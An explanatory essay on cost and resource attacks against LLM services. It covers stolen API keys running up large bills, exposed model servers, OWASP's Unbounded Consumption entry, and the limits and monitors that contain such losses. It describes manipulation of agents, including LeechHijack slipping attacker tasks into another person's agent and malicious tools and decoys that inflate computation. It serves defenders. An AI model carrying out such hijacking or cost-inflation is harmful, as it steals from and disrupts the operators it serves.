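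Attackers have also run up large bills for much smaller organisations. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, someone used its compromised Google key to run up $82,314 in roughly two days, about 38 years of its normal spending. The developers asked Google for relief but had not received any by early March.

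The victim does not always pay. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, lost credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, but the model's developer had given it those credits for free (METR, 2026). One of METR's researchers had put an application for running agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the application's AI-written code silently turned off the login check. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its key, and got it.

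METR gave three reasons for missing the theft. First, it wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill that could have alerted it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that key. Second, its dashboard didn't show every user the rate-limited requests. Third, METR often runs very large experiments and was used to odd errors, so it had learned to ignore some of the signs. The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day, which would stand out at most companies of METR's size.

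Attackers don't need a key if a model server is open to the internet. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign against servers with no login, which the attackers found through search engines for internet-connected machines. They often began trying to exploit a server within hours after it appeared in the results. The owner of a server running an open model loses computing capacity and electricity, while the owner of a chatbot that passes requests to a commercial model is billed for the tokens.

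### Does theft count as denial of wallet?

Whether LLMjacking counts as denial of wallet depends on whether the attacker must intend to run up the bill. A thief wants working access, and a sudden large charge may lead the victim to revoke the key. On this view, LLMjacking is theft of a service and the bill is a by-product. The tests with a single token of output fit this view, since the thieves were trying not to attract attention. The attacker who used "burn and rotate" also watched the victim's billing page, but this may have been a way to judge how long the access would last, so the motive is unclear.

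Someone who has to pay $82,000 has little reason to care whether the attacker meant to steal or to sabotage, and a spending cap limits the loss in both cases. The broad definition, based on the victim's loss, is therefore more useful to someone protecting an account. However, it is misleading as evidence about crafted inputs, because a thief can cause a million-dollar loss with requests that each cost no more than normal.

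LeechHijack, an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, falls between the two. It slips the attacker's own tasks into another person's agent, which carries them out while its outputs still look normal. The attacker gets free computation, as someone with a stolen key does, but gets it by manipulating the agent.

Every large loss described here, from the free use of Sourcegraph's model in 2023 to the cases in Google's report, began with stolen or exposed access. The evidence that crafted inputs, such as planted decoys and malicious tools, can cause large bills comes from experiments rather than these public incidents. Such attacks may have happened unnoticed, since the answers stay correct and the extra charges look like heavier use. Most criminals, though, have a much better reason to steal access, because they can resell a stolen key but earn nothing from running up a victim's bill.

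## Unbounded Consumption: the renamed entry and the limits it asks for

In the 2025 edition of its list, published in November 2024, OWASP renamed Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption and moved it from fourth place to tenth. The 2023 entry defined the risk as an attacker using a model in a way that consumes exceptional resources. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model on an input. The new definition is more useful to developers because they can control what their application permits, but not what attackers try.

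The entry's first sentence, though, wrongly describes Unbounded Consumption as the process in which a model generates outputs from prompts. That process is inference, so the description would make every chatbot answer a security risk. An editor probably put the wrong subject in the sentence, since the next one begins with "Inference". The second paragraph gives the usable definition.

OWASP kept the examples of flooding with variable-length inputs, context window overflow and unusually demanding queries. It dropped recursive context expansion, which is no great loss, but it also dropped the query that fills a queue with tasks and the web page that makes a tool request more pages. Those two examples were among the best parts of the 2023 text, and agents became much more common soon afterwards. The new entry still recommends limiting queued actions, but it no longer includes the example that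 explained this recommendation.

The additions are denial of wallet and three kinds of model copying. In 2023, copying had its own entry, Model Theft, in tenth place.

### Is it one vulnerability?

OWASP justifies the merger in a single sentence. Attacks that disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone its model "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability". Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

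1. Disrupting a service, running up its bill and copying its model all take many inferences or very costly ones.
2. An attacker can make those inferences only if the application fails to control its use.
3. Attacks that depend on the same failure exploit the same vulnerability.
4. The three therefore belong in one entry.

This works well for outages and bills. A long answer can slow down a server or cost its owner money, depending on who runs the model, and the same limit reduces both harms.

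Copying a model is harder to fit under the name "Unbounded Consumption." One of OWASP's references is Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. That is a lot of text, but the researchers bought it at the normal price, for less than $500, and nothing about their use was uncontrolled. If an application allowed each account 100 requests a day and each request yielded one example, one account would need 520 days to collect 52,000, but a hundred accounts would need less than six.

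Another reference, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The attack relied on features that let users adjust the probabilities of tokens and see the results. OWASP now recommends restricting these features, which is good advice but has little to do with how much a model is used. The restriction also affects honest developers, who use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is.

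OWASP's best reply is that "excessive" depends on what the application is for. A shop's customer service bot has no reason to answer 52,000 unrelated questions for one customer, however little they cost, and a quota would at least slow the copying. This reply is convincing for a narrow application, but less so for a company that sells general access to a model, because someone copying the model can look just like a good customer.

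Side channels fit even less well. A side channel reveals information indirectly, for instance through response times or error messages. OWASP suggests that attackers could exploit a model's input filters to obtain its weights but doesn't explain how. The closest case among its references is Proof Pudding, in which two researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's email filter left in message headers and used them to build a copy of the filter. The mistake there was exposing the scores, and the proper repair for a side channel is to close it. A rate limit can slow the attacker, because side channels are often noisy and halving the error of an average takes four times as many measurements, but it doesn't stop the leak.

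The 2025 entry's definition no longer covers copying a model's weights from a badly protected server, because the thief doesn't run any inferences. The entry still recommends access controls for model repositories and an inventory of models in use, which help against this kind of theft.

A stolen key is primarily a failure of access control, because the service works as it should but for the wrong person. OWASP has a strong argument that the lack of a cap is a second failure, because it lets the bill reach $82,000. That argument fails only when the stolen credential also controls the limits, as it did at Sourcegraph.

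The recommended controls are the best evidence against treating outages, high bills and model copying as one vulnerability. About half of the fifteen limit or manage use, for example by capping input sizes and request rates or setting timeouts. Most of the others, such as watermarking outputs so that the owner can recognise them later, are meant to counter copying and would not reduce anyone's bill. Merging the entries may also have had a practical purpose, since the 2025 list needed room for new entries on system prompts and vector databases. Grouping outages with bills makes sense, but copying would be better as a separate entry.

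### A loop with no attacker

The new definition fits cases with no attacker better than the old one does. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent keeps trying without success. The agent in the first section's example added 2,000 tokens at each step, and its input cost $20.40 over 50 steps. If this agent adds tokens at the same rate for 200 steps, its input will cost about $322 without caching.

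This would not have counted as model denial of service in 2023, because the definition required an attacker. It does count as Unbounded Consumption, at least if a user whose single request sets off hundreds of inferences has "conducted" them. Eilon Cohen, head of research at the security company Pillar Security, similarly told ReversingLabs that the loop exhausts the budget and slows the service whether an attacker or a confused agent caused it.

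A loop of this kind can be both a reliability bug and a security problem, because an attacker who discovers it can trigger it deliberately. A limit on steps handles both accidental and deliberate loops, and the developer usually has to set it before knowing which will occur.

### The 2026 edition

In the current edition, which OWASP (2026) dates August 3, 2026, Unbounded Consumption rose to sixth place, overtaking Misinformation, Improper Output Handling and the entries on hidden context and vector databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a change of emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which attackers trigger very expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". OWASP names crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as ways to do this, so the entry covers agents again. The Chinese-language introduction *淺談OWASP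 Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) reports that OWASP also lists "Large-Context Abuse".

The new emphasis on cost asymmetry makes the entry less coherent, because the 2026 definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still includes model cloning. Cost asymmetry describes heavy requests to a free chatbot well, but it fits cloning poorly, since the attacker often pays the full price and profits from the copy.

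The ranking method also changed. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. This time, Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year to override hundreds of practitioners.

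How OWASP combined the two is less clear. It can't have been a plain average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incident record, so its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Sensitive Information Disclosure is second on the final list, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If it was second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it first, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may instead have combined scores, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more than one place. Either way, the final order doesn't show how much of Unbounded Consumption's rise came from real incidents and how much from practitioners' worries.

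OWASP explains prompt injection's low count as a sign that defences are working. This may be right, but the argument is risky because if a high count means a serious risk and a low count means good defences, no count can show that the voters were wrong. The count could also be low for other reasons. For example, a classifier might label an injection as Excessive Agency if it made an agent delete data.

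Incident counts could mislead about Unbounded Consumption in a similar way. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software, and a company that pays a large bill after losing a key may never report it to one. A count also gives a $50 loss the same weight as a $1 million loss. The 2026 ranking is better evidence than the 2023 vote that practitioners' concerns have some connection to reported failures, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen or how much they cost. Sixth place is also relative, so an entry can rise because others have fallen.

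### Which limits stop which attacks

In 2025, OWASP recommended limits on input size and the number of requests, timeouts, and general resource management. It didn't specifically mention a cap on output tokens or spending, although denial of wallet was one of its examples. The 2026 edition fills much of this gap. Invicti reports that it calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent's task when its consumption becomes abnormal.

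| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | Inputs that nearly fill the context window | Short prompts that cause long answers | They can't submit long documents |
| Requests per user | Floods from one account | A few very heavy requests | Busy users have to wait |
| Tokens per user | Repeated heavy requests from one account | Attacks spread over many accounts | Heavy users run out |
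| Output and reasoning tokens per request | Endless answers | Attacks spread over many calls | Hard questions may get no answer |
| Steps per agent task | Loops and tools that never finish | A few very expensive steps | Long jobs stop halfway |
| Total spending | Charges above the cap | Losses up to the cap | The service stops for everyone |
| Monitoring | Unusual use that someone acts on in time | Attacks that resemble heavy use | False alarms may block them |

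The limits work much better together than alone. The chatbot from the first section runs on Fable 5.2 and allows 100 requests a day, so one user can cost the operator $1,210 a day. Limiting inputs to 8,000 tokens reduces the cost of the most expensive request from $12.10 to only $5.18, because the attacker can still ask for 128,000 tokens of output. Also limiting output to 4,000 tokens reduces it to about 22 cents, so one user can cost at most $22.40 a day. Someone with a thousand free accounts could still cost the operator $22,400 a day.

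An input limit has to cover everything the model reads. If it applies only to the user's message, a long web page or tool result can get past it. Even a limit on all input does little against ThinkTrap, whose prompts are 20 tokens long, or against short decoys like those in OverThink.

Request limits are easy to set up but don't account for the size of each request. They can also be unfair if the application identifies users by network address, since everyone at a university may share a few addresses.

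Token budgets are fairer, but they need care because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. Suppose a user has 50,000 tokens left and sends 100 requests at the same moment. If the application only checks that the user has some tokens left, it may accept them all, and at 128,000 output tokens each they could cost $512. It is safer to reserve the largest permitted output before each request starts and return the unused part afterwards, but honest users who send several requests at once may then have to wait for tokens they won't use.

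An attacker can use a decoy in a web page to exhaust an honest user's token budget, denying service to someone the budget is meant to protect. With 50,000 reasoning tokens a day, a user can ask about 166 easy questions at 300 tokens each. If every question also triggers a decoy that raises its use to 13,800 tokens, the budget runs out during the fourth question. The operator's loss is still limited.

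### Stopping a single answer

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence in the sponge paper. Before releasing a model, its developer measures how much time or energy natural inputs take and sets a threshold. The system then cuts off any inference that exceeds it. The system doesn't need to detect an attack, and the cutoff limits the damage from inputs nobody has thought of yet.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. If the developer sets it at the 99th percentile of natural inputs, one legitimate request in a hundred fails, and an attacker can still aim just below it. The attacker's potential gain depends on the gap between typical and maximum use, which is large for reasoning models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a cap of 12,000 tokens, roughly the average for competition maths, would have cut off many legitimate answers while doing little to limit ReasoningBomb's puzzles. A model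 that reaches the cap while it is still reasoning may return nothing, and the operator still pays for the tokens.

In some systems, stopping a computation early is dangerous. A self-driving car can't just stop analyzing a camera image, so it needs a fallback that uses less compute and always finishes in time.

More elaborate defences try to tell harmful generation from useful work. *PD3F* (2025) presents a two-stage method. It first estimates the resources each request will need and schedules requests accordingly, so that heavy ones don't crowd out the rest when many arrive together. It then ends excessive outputs early. In tests on six models, it raised the number of users that a server under attack could handle by 500% in the best case. Keeping a service usable is a more realistic aim than blocking every attack.

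RecurrentDetector, from *Breaking the Loop* (2025), detects a narrower problem, output that has begun to repeat itself. It is a small classifier that monitors the model's internal activations while the model generates text. It was right in 95.24% of cases and had an F1 score of 0.87, a measure that combines the share of loops found with the share of alarms that are correct. Together, the two figures imply that about one test case in five or six was a loop, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 80% of the time.

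Loops are presumably much rarer in ordinary traffic, which would make false alarms matter more. If one answer in a thousand is a loop and a detector wrongly flags 3% of the others, it raises about thirty false alarms for every real loop. RecurrentDetector is designed to detect repetition, so it may miss long reasoning that doesn't repeat. Both defences are mainly for people who run their own models, because customers who pay by the token normally can't read a model's activations or change how the provider schedules requests.

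### Agents, spending caps and monitoring

A cap on each answer isn't enough for agents, since Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool spread its work over many calls, so the operator has to count tokens and steps over the whole task. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and limits on how much an agent can do at once. A limit of 20 tool calls alone would stop a legitimate job that needs 30, but could still let a malicious tool do a lot of damage in 10. A token or dollar budget for the task is closer to what the operator cares about, and the agent could ask the user before going over it.

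Spending caps are the most important limit against stolen keys, because a thief can send ordinary requests. A $500 monthly cap that stopped the service when reached would have prevented more than 99% of the Mexican company's $82,314 bill without affecting its normal use.

A spending cap needs to stop the service, but some budgets only send an alert. Google Cloud's documentation has long warned that setting a budget does not by itself cap spending. A cap that does stop requests may still act late if it depends on delayed billing data. If a thief spends $100,000 a day, the rate in the worst incidents Google reported, a ten-minute delay costs about $700 and a one-day delay costs the full $100,000. Prepaid credit is a hard limit as long as the account doesn't top itself up automatically.

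Giving each key and application its own cap limits the outage an attacker can cause by using up a budget. If someone exhausts the public chatbot's budget, the company's internal tools keep working. The 2025 entry's advice to degrade gracefully also applies here. An application near its cap could switch to a cheaper model or give shorter answers before it stops altogether.

Monitoring covers some of what the fixed limits miss, but only if someone or something responds. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of its separate guide to AI security, lists three options: take no action, automatically filter, slow or block requests, or pass the case to a person. It recommends adjusting the thresholds to balance accuracy against usability and alert fatigue. METR's loss of $600,000 in credits shows why this is hard, since its staff had learned to ignore odd errors. Slowing a suspicious account is often a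 better first response than blocking it, because it limits how fast a thief can spend and gives the operator time to check, while delaying an honest user with a large job only a little.
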